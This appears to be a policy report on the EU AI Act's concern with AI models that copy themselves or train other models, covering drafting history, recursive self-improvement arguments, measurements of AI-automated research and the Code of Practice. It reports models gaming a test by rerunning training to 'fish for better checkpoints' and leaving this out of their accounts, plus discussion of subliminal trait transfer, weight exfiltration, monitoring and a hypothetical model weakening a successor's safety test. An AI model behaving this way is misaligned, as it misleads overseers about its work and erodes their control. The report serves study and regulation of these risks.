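# General-purpose AI models that train other models as a systemic risk in the EU AI Act

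## What Recital 110 says and where its words came from

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" among the dangers that advanced AI models could pose. The Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it governs particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter governs general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. That chapter places extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk". Recital 110, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, illustrates what the legislators meant by that term.

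*Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition, has two halves. The first describes systemic risk broadly, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, and damage to democratic processes and economic security. These risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, can arise at any point in its lifecycle, and depend among other things on the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The second half lists eight more specific concerns, which the drafters attribute to "international approaches". The risk of models copying themselves or training other models is fifth, after the control of physical systems and before harmful bias.

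### The law around the recital

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by use and had no separate regime for models. A single model that could serve thousands of uses did not fit this scheme well. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, describes how legislators added rules for such models. Uuk is not a neutral source, having helped to shape these provisions at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, but the sequence of events is clear enough. The Slovenian presidency of the Council raised the question in November 2021, the member states accepted some obligations for general-purpose systems in late 2022, and in June 2023 the Parliament proposed a dedicated regime for what it called foundation models.

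In the final law, point 63 of *Article 3* (European Commission's edition) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which matters for models a company does not release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a rule of thumb that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

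Only some of these models are classed as models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure directly, the legislators added a proxy. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold.

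Under the definition in Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning through the companies and products that build on a model. Article 55(1)(b) contains the operative duty. Providers of models in this class must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (SpringLex, *Article 55*, 2024, a copy of the Official Journal text). The duty covers risks that may stem from developing a model, placing it on the market or using it.

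Recital 110 adds no duty to these. The articles of an EU regulation lay down obligations, and the recitals give the legislators' reasons for them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendment, explains that a recital has no binding force by itself, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles. So the Commission could not fine a company for breaching Recital 110. It could, however, cite the recital to argue that a model's ability to train other models belongs among the "possible systemic risks" of Article 55, and a company that had never considered the matter would find that argument hard to answer. A risk listed in the recital must still fit the definition in Article 3(65) to count as systemic.

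### From Washington to the G7

The wording began in the United States, in voluntary commitments that several AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets them out. The first commitment was on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. It listed five areas that the companies would give significant attention to, the fourth being the capacity of models to copy themselves or "self-replicate". The document doesn't mention models that train other models. Its commitments on particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model released by then.

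Testers were already trying to measure self-replication. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that GPT-4 had been tested on whether it could set up an open-source language model on a new server.

The White House document also included a promise to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Three months later, on 30 October 2023, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI and called on companies to commit to it. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has eleven actions. The first, on testing and reducing risks, includes a list of seven risks that is clearly based on the American one. It repeats the five White House areas in the same order with small additions, including "or training other models".

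A comparison of three passages shows how closely the EU's drafters then followed the G7 text.

| Passage | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and training | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Same words as the G7 |
| Weapons | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | Same words as the G7, comma still missing |
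| Chain reactions | No such item | "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | Same words as the G7 |

Both the G7 code and the recital say "design acquisition" where "design, acquisition" was meant, and this shared error is good evidence that the recital's drafters copied the code. All seven G7 items also appear in the recital, in the same order. The recital's remaining item, on intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", has no counterpart in the G7 list, so the drafters either took it from another source or wrote it themselves. They kept it separate from the item on copying and training.

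The public record does not show who added the four words about training at the G7. The code names no drafters, and the leaders' statement does not discuss individual risks. *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023), a Yomiuri Shimbun report republished by Asia News Network, says the G7 agreed in principle at an informal meeting in Kyoto on 9 October, on a draft that already had eleven items, but does not say who wrote which item. The EU takes part in the G7 alongside the seven member states, so when its legislators credited "international approaches", they were at least partly crediting a text that the EU had itself endorsed.

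The idea was already in circulation in May 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for nine dangerous capabilities. The paper was written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. One of the nine capabilities is "AI development", which means that a model could build new AI systems from scratch, including dangerous ones, adapt existing models to perform better on tasks relevant to extreme risks, or, as an assistant, make people building such systems much more productive. Another is "self-proliferation", which covers a model breaking out of its environment, copying out its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), earning money and renting computers on which to run other AI systems.

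The pairing resembles the G7's, and the paper is a plausible but unproven source for it. The G7 phrase uses none of the paper's vocabulary, and the code cites no research. Shevlane and colleagues also treated AI development and self-proliferation as separate capabilities and described each one separately, whereas the G7 negotiators put copying and training into a single line.

### Through the trilogue

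The phrase entered the AI Act late, during the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission settle the final text of an EU law. By late November 2023, four rounds had passed without agreement on foundation models. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 24 November, left that topic to a later paper. The fifth round was due on 6 December. France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023), they preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and on 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise to keep the talks going.

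The later paper, the Council of the European Union's second note of the same title, followed on 28 November. Its annex has draft rules for general-purpose models but no recital on systemic risk, and it doesn't mention copying or training. The draft set the presumption at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the final law. It also included a separate test of reach, which a model would presumably meet once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Systemic risk meant the potential for serious damage to "products, capital and services" and to society as a whole. The draft already referred to "international approaches", though in another provision, under which providers were to take them into account when helping to draw up codes of practice.

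The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December has a "clarifying recital" on systemic risk that differs from the present Recital 110 by only a few words. It uses the G7's wording for copying, self-replication and the training of other models. That wording therefore first appears in the published drafts between 28 November and 6 December 2023, about five weeks after the G7 leaders' statement. The proposal's heading refers to an earlier "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had drafted at least the earlier versions. The drafts don't show whether a Commission official also wrote the recital.

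Other changes that week matter for models that train models. The threshold fell to 10^25. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks expanded to cover risks from a model's development. In November, it had covered only risks from placing a model on the market, putting it into service or using it. A model that helps build its successor does so during the successor's development, often before any customer has seen the result.

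On 7 December 2023, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* relayed a Euractiv report that negotiators had provisionally agreed the rules for general-purpose AI models. A deal on the whole Act followed within two days. The recital hardly changed after that. It was Recital 60m in the text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, which no longer referred to "otherwise harmful content". Later, "devote attention" became "pay attention". The December draft and the final law both say "the ways in vulnerability discovery", mistakenly leaving out "which" after "in". According to European Sources Online, the Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. By then, Recital 60m had been renumbered as Recital 110.

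These drafts show no sign that anyone debated the training of other models as a subject in its own right. It was added as part of a list. The drafting history therefore offers little help in working out what the legislators intended, though this does not deprive the words of effect, because a court reads the text that was adopted.

### From "and" to "or"

A late change from "and" to "or" in the definition of systemic risk mattered more than any change to the recital. The proposal of 6 December required a significant impact on the internal market due to reach, *and* actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written just after the December deal, still gives the definition with "and". In the published Act, the impact may be due to reach *or* to such negative effects. The published drafts do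 not make clear when the word changed or who requested it.

Under the December wording, a very capable model with few users might have fallen outside the definition of systemic risk. If reach and harm were both necessary, a company that licensed its model to only twenty laboratories could argue that the model posed no systemic risk, even if it could design and train other systems with little human help. Under the final wording, a foreseeable threat to public security can satisfy the market-impact requirement without a large number of users.

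Reach still matters under the Act. The number of business users is still one of the criteria by which the European Commission may designate a model, and the Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives reach as one reason why a model below the computing threshold might still pose systemic risk. But a systemic risk no longer has to involve wide use. The other conditions remain, including the one about spreading across the value chain, which is harder to apply to a model that nobody outside the company uses.

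### What the drafters left undefined

Article 3 of the Act as adopted contains 68 definitions, but none covers "training", "self-replicating" or "training other models". The closest is point 29, which defines training data as data used to train an AI system through "fitting its learnable parameters". This suggests that training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs better. The definition does not settle how much of the work a model must do to count as training another. It might run the whole process alone, write code that engineers then check and launch, or only produce the examples from which the other model learns.

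The drafters also did not specify which "other models" they meant. A large model trains another model whether it produces a small spam filter or a more capable successor to itself. The recital sets no threshold of size or ability to separate these cases, and it does not indicate whether it matters that both models belong to the same company.

Recital 110 gives no example of the harm that could follow from models copying themselves or training other models, and doesn't identify who would be harmed. It is more specific about other risks. Models could lower the barriers to entry for chemical and biological weapons, bias could put individuals, communities and societies at risk, and disinformation could threaten democratic values. The European Commission's summary of the recital in its public questions and answers mentions weapons development, control over autonomous models, and discrimination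 or disinformation, but leaves out copying and training. The practical meaning of the recital's words was left to the Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet their duties under the Act.

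## What it means for a model to train other models, and why that could be dangerous

The recital's phrase "training other models" can describe any of four activities. A model can supply another model's training data or grade its answers. It can carry out research tasks that people set. It could design and train its own successor without help. Or successive models could each build a better one, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. AI companies use models to supply training data and grade answers every day, but nobody has yet demonstrated recursive self-improvement.

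### From training data to successors

The most routine case is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Developers use it to make small, cheap models that keep much of a large model's ability. They also train models on synthetic data, meaning text or code that another model wrote, and use models to grade answers so that training can reinforce the good ones. The teacher and student can be the same model, as in SDPO, a method that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces. Ordinary reinforcement learning on coding problems gives a model one score per attempt, so a program that crashes gets a zero with no information about why it failed. SDPO also uses the error message. The model with the message in its input acts as the teacher, and the same model without the message is the student.

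Nearly every provider uses models to train other models. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) excludes most of this, because work such as distilling a small customer-service chatbot requires no capability specific to the most advanced models. However, a teacher model can pass on more to the model it trains than its developers intend.

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. In the design, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The continuations never mention cats. The researchers train a student model on them, and the student sometimes picks up the obsession, naming cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably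 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The effect depends on teacher and student sharing a base model. Imitating the teacher's outputs probably pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, which transfers a trait only if both started from the same weights. The numbers therefore don't seem to contain a code that any model could learn, and a filter that looks for suspicious content would find nothing to remove. A preference for cats is harmless, but a company that trains one model on the outputs of a closely related one could pass on a tendency to deceive in the same way. How far the result extends is disputed. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper traces the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. If that is right, full-scale training may be less prone to the effect. OpenAI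 doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the GPT models.

Research under human direction goes further, because the model does some of the developers' own work. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems.) Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for the model never mentions Sol's work on Luna. Such work is still relevant to risk when humans direct it, because the "AI development" capability that Shevlane and colleagues described also covers assistants to human developers.

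A model that created a successor on its own would choose the data, design the experiments, run the training and fix what broke, while people supplied only the computers. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, describes the nearest public example. Agents running on Anthropic's model Claude studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) to that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

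Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for a model that builds its own successor. This report uses it for the loop that follows if the successor is also better at building models. One small demonstration, which Kirgis and colleagues list, is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a population of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system keeps the agents that do well on programming tests and uses them as the starting point for further changes. This improves the software around a language model, but the model's weights and parts of the search procedure stay the same.

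Self-replication differs from all of these. A model that copies its weights to another server and starts running there hasn't trained anything or become more capable. The danger is that people may shut down one copy and miss the others. A model could train a successor without copying itself, and a company that wants ten thousand AI researchers can start that many copies of its model itself.

### The argument from feedback

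The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). He added the condition that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

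The present-day version needs four premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of AI research.
2. Automating that work speeds up progress.
3. The gains feed back, so that each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
4. People lose the ability to check or correct the result.

Automation could speed up AI research without the gains compounding. AI development would then get a large boost and settle at a new pace. Eth and Davidson worry that faster development, though not harmful in itself, could bring dangerous capabilities before anyone is ready for them, and that safeguards adequate for one generation of models would fail for the next.

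Their paper, written for the research organisation Forethought, focuses on the feedback and examines what would happen if AI fully automated AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, through better training methods, data and model designs. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but the easy discoveries come first, so each further gain takes more work.

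A single number, *r*, measures the balance. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort produces *r* doublings of software efficiency, meaning the capability obtained from a given amount of computing. Cumulative effort must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI workforce grows in step with efficiency, so it has also doubled. Dividing the added work among twice as many workers means each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

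If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones run as follows.

| Value of *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | about 6 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | about 53 years |

With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and with *r* at 0.7 it takes about 35% more. A modest difference in *r* therefore separates an explosion from a long slowdown. The model cannot hold indefinitely at 1.2, though, because infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years, so returns would have to fall before then.

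Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. A capability that now takes 10^25 operations to train would then take about 10^22, far below the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Eth and Davidson argue more generally that rapid software progress would quickly make rules based on computing power outdated.

They conclude that *r* is probably above one, because software efficiency seems to have grown faster than the research effort behind it. For example, between 2012 and 2017, the computing needed to run image-recognition systems at a fixed accuracy fell to an eighteenth, halving roughly every 15 months. They measure effort by the number of human researchers, which is a crude proxy. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson guesses that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years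 of progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, think the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise, and they call for experiments. They seem right, because the estimates of *r* come from human researchers with a growing supply of chips, and the argument applies them to AI researchers with a fixed supply.

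The main objection is that AI research is largely experimental, and experiments need chips. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more hardware, each would have a hundredth of the computing power, and most would spend their time waiting. Training a new generation of models can also take months, however clever the researchers are. Eth and Davidson accept that both constraints would slow progress, but they reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. If a new method halves the computing power needed for each experiment, the same chips can run twice as many.

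This reply works best for experiments that researchers can run on small models, and less well if important discoveries show up only at the largest scale, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to make their largest models larger. Anthropic, which has commercial reasons to expect rapid progress, also lists chip production and electricity among the things that could hold it back. But the supply of hardware is not fixed, and its growth would weaken the objection.

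### How much of AI research AI can do

AI systems already do very well on tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, its best model achieved roughly a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, the speed-up was about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The agents in the weak-supervisor project also had a score to improve.

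Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing and full web access to produce a publishable paper. The original authors then graded the result. This design has an advantage over standard tests because the answers were not online and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

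Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them, though the faults they found do not seem to be matters of taste.

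*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a different test, in which Epoch AI examined whether a model could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human method it had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of time on a GPU (the kind of chip used for AI) and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better but still fell short, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. The test covered a single task, and the tested models were no longer the newest when Epoch AI published the results.

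So the first premise holds for engineering and for research with a fixed target, but not yet for choosing questions or recognising a dead end. The main disagreement is over how much this gap matters. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI can speed this up even if it never acquires good judgment. The company also sees signs that models' judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, these figures can show a trend but not that the models have better judgment than its staff.

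### Whether AI is speeding up progress

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) introduces a measure of how much of Anthropic's own research AI now does, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

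The direction of change is hard to doubt, but the exact share is less certain because the company's own model did the rating. A share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If AI does a quarter of the work and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, progress may hardly speed up.

Output figures have a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that the increase still implies that each researcher's output more than doubled, if the code is as good as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

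METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with unusual access to the company's internal data. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

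Anthropic's later jump could instead be a one-off gain from training models to reason at length, arriving about a year after OpenAI's. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced such models. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. METR's interviews and internal data count against this explanation, but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how strongly.

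OpenAI's figures show an even sharper change. In November 2026, it published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

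That does not mean OpenAI's research became seven times faster. Loss changed unusually little in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, since OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, which loss doesn't capture. OpenAI also had only a small amount of unseen code to test on. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, which would explain the bend. The loss data cannot rule this out, because they show that progress in pretraining sped up but not whether AI was the reason.

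None of these measurements directly tests the feedback premise. A doubling of pace could be the start of a feedback loop or a one-time increase, and distinguishing the two would take several more generations of models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, but that conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of compounding.

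### Whether people can still check the work

The evidence on the fourth premise is thinner, but some of it is concrete. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. In their working notes, both recognised that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeated runs out of its final account, while Fable 5 gave them only a brief mention. Owen and Bye caught this because they checked everything by hand. A company running thousands of agents could not check every result this way.

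IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its live monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a human reviews the 50 or so with the highest priority. The low blocking rate may mean that the agents seldom do anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses some dangerous actions.

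People at Anthropic can still stop a training run or reject a result, so they have not lost control in the sense the argument requires. But they already depend on automated systems to flag what they should check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan's reason is that the company is uncertain about alignment, meaning whether its models will act as people intend.

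## How the Code of Practice turns the words into duties

The Code of Practice turns the recital's phrase into two capabilities that providers must consider and one risk, loss of control, that they must always assess. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. Companies that sign and follow the Code should face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

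### Two capabilities and one risk

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) separates systemic risks from their sources, which are factors that might give rise to a risk alone or in combination. Appendix 1.3.1 lists 14 capabilities as possible sources. Item 10 covers the ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment", and item 11 the ability to "automate AI research and development". The recital's reference to models copying themselves therefore falls under item 10, and its reference to models training other models falls mostly under item 11, though neither item uses the recital's wording about training.

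One of the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4 is loss of control, which means humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It may emerge from self-replication, self-improvement or "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", among other things. Automated AI research is therefore a possible source of a specified risk, but is not a specified risk itself.

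In the chapter's glossary, "model" on its own means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, while "AI model" means any model. The wording therefore covers a model that autonomously builds a small, specialised model, but the model that humans might lose control of must be one with systemic risk. Because the definition refers to "a model", that could apparently be either the successor or the model that built it.

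The Code's duties are more specific about models copying themselves than about models training other models. Signatories must keep models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights. If a model's weights get out in a serious security breach, the company has five days from learning of its model's involvement to report the breach. Signatories must also check training data for signs of tampering, including by models, because the chapter's definition of insider threats covers AI models as well as employees. But no reporting deadline applies specifically to a model that trains another without permission.

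### How automated research lost its separate place

The first draft, from November 2024, treated automated AI research as a separate risk, according to summaries by the law firms DLA Piper and Gilbert + Tobin. Over the next eight months, the drafters moved it under loss of control and dropped the reference to speed.

| Version | Place of automated AI research | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Separate systemic risk | Much faster AI development, with unpredictable results |
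| December 2024 | Part of "loss of human oversight" | Capabilities that "could greatly accelerate" AI research, with unpredictable results |
| March 2025 | Part of "loss of control" | Unpredictable emergence of new systemic-risk models without adequate safeguards |
| July 2025 (final) | Possible origin of "loss of control" | Humans unable to direct, modify or shut down a model |

Under the first draft, a model that made human researchers ten times as productive could have counted as a systemic risk even if those researchers stayed fully in charge. The final wording covers a model only if it creates or improves other models "autonomously" and the harm is a loss of control.

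The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still listed the "ability to train and develop itself or other models" among the capabilities to consider. This wording, which was close to the recital's, was gone by March. The chairs also explained in the second draft that capabilities are not risks in themselves.

Critics of the first draft had made the same point. *EU AI Act* (2024), from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main platform for sharing open AI models, argued that automated AI research "is not in itself a risk or even a hazard", and is at most a risk factor for others. The company also suspected that the drafters had borrowed their categories from the safety policies of a few large developers and neglected more likely harms, such as faulty AI-written code in critical systems. ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of an association of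 computing professionals, also asked the drafters to remove automated AI research from the list.

Hugging Face's reasoning was sound, since research causes harm only through what it leads to. But the first draft had identified a possible harm, development too fast to predict. The drafters could have made that the risk and listed automated research as its source. Instead, they kept only the part about loss of control.

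Other groups objected to different omissions. By March 2025, the chairs had also removed large-scale discrimination from the mandatory list, which still left out other risks to fundamental rights. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that some of the risks they had considered were serious but better handled by other laws or by the Act's rules on AI systems. The digital rights organisation CDT replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the rules on AI systems might not apply, because a system built on a systemic-risk model can fall outside the Act's scope. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and from child sexual abuse material had become voluntary.

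*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, took no position on the list. It focused on the burden of the duties, objecting to six-monthly assessments, detailed security rules and generous access for outside evaluators.

### Harms that leave people in control

Suppose a company automates most of its research, but its staff can still stop or correct every model. Its products improve so quickly that governments and other companies cannot adapt, and a few executives gain power that nobody outside can check. None of this is loss of control as the Code defines it, so whether the company has to deal with it depends on Measure 2.1, the Code's open-ended search for risks.

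Under this measure, signatories list risks that could be systemic, drawing on five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones their model poses. The examples they must draw on include concentration of power, which was missing from the corresponding list in the March draft. Very fast AI progress is not an example, though a signatory could list it as a risk to society as a whole.

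The provider decides whether a risk is systemic, and it has room to conclude that it is not. The risk must meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the condition that it can spread across the value chain, and the Code treats speed only as a contributing characteristic. A company could accept that automated research concentrates power and still argue that the effect does not spread through the businesses that use its models. It would have to describe in its Model Report how it searched for risks, so the AI Office would at least see its approach.

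Even if the company identifies such a risk, its duties are looser. It must define measurable tiers of danger for a specified risk, but may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable. The duty to forecast when a model will reach the next tier applies only to risks that have tiers, so a company that chose other criteria for concentration of power would not have to make a forecast for it.

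The assessment does account for fast progress indirectly. Companies must leave a safety margin to allow for capability gains after testing, and they must forecast when their models will reach the next tier for cyberattacks and weapons as well as for loss of control. If automated research brings those tiers closer, an honest forecast will include earlier dates. These duties cover the effect of fast progress on known dangers, but not the possibility that fast progress is itself a danger.

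### One model through the process

The following example shows how the duties work together. Its numbers and tiers are invented, but its steps come from the Code. A signatory's new model can take a goal and do a week of research engineering alone, writing the code, running the experiments and delivering a working result. The company must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

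The company must assess loss of control even if it thinks the danger is unlikely. Measure 2.2 requires scenarios showing how the risk might materialise. One scenario could be that the model works on its successor's training code and weakens a safety test, and the engineers miss the change among thousands of others. Another could be that it writes training data that passes on a tendency to resist correction, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The March draft required at least one scenario for each risk, whereas the final Code lets the company choose the number, as long as it is appropriate.

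**Evaluation.** Measure 3.2 requires tests at least as good as the state of the art, including open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behaviour. The company gives the model 20 unpublished projects that each took an engineer a week, and the model completes 14. It completes one of ten projects that each took three months.

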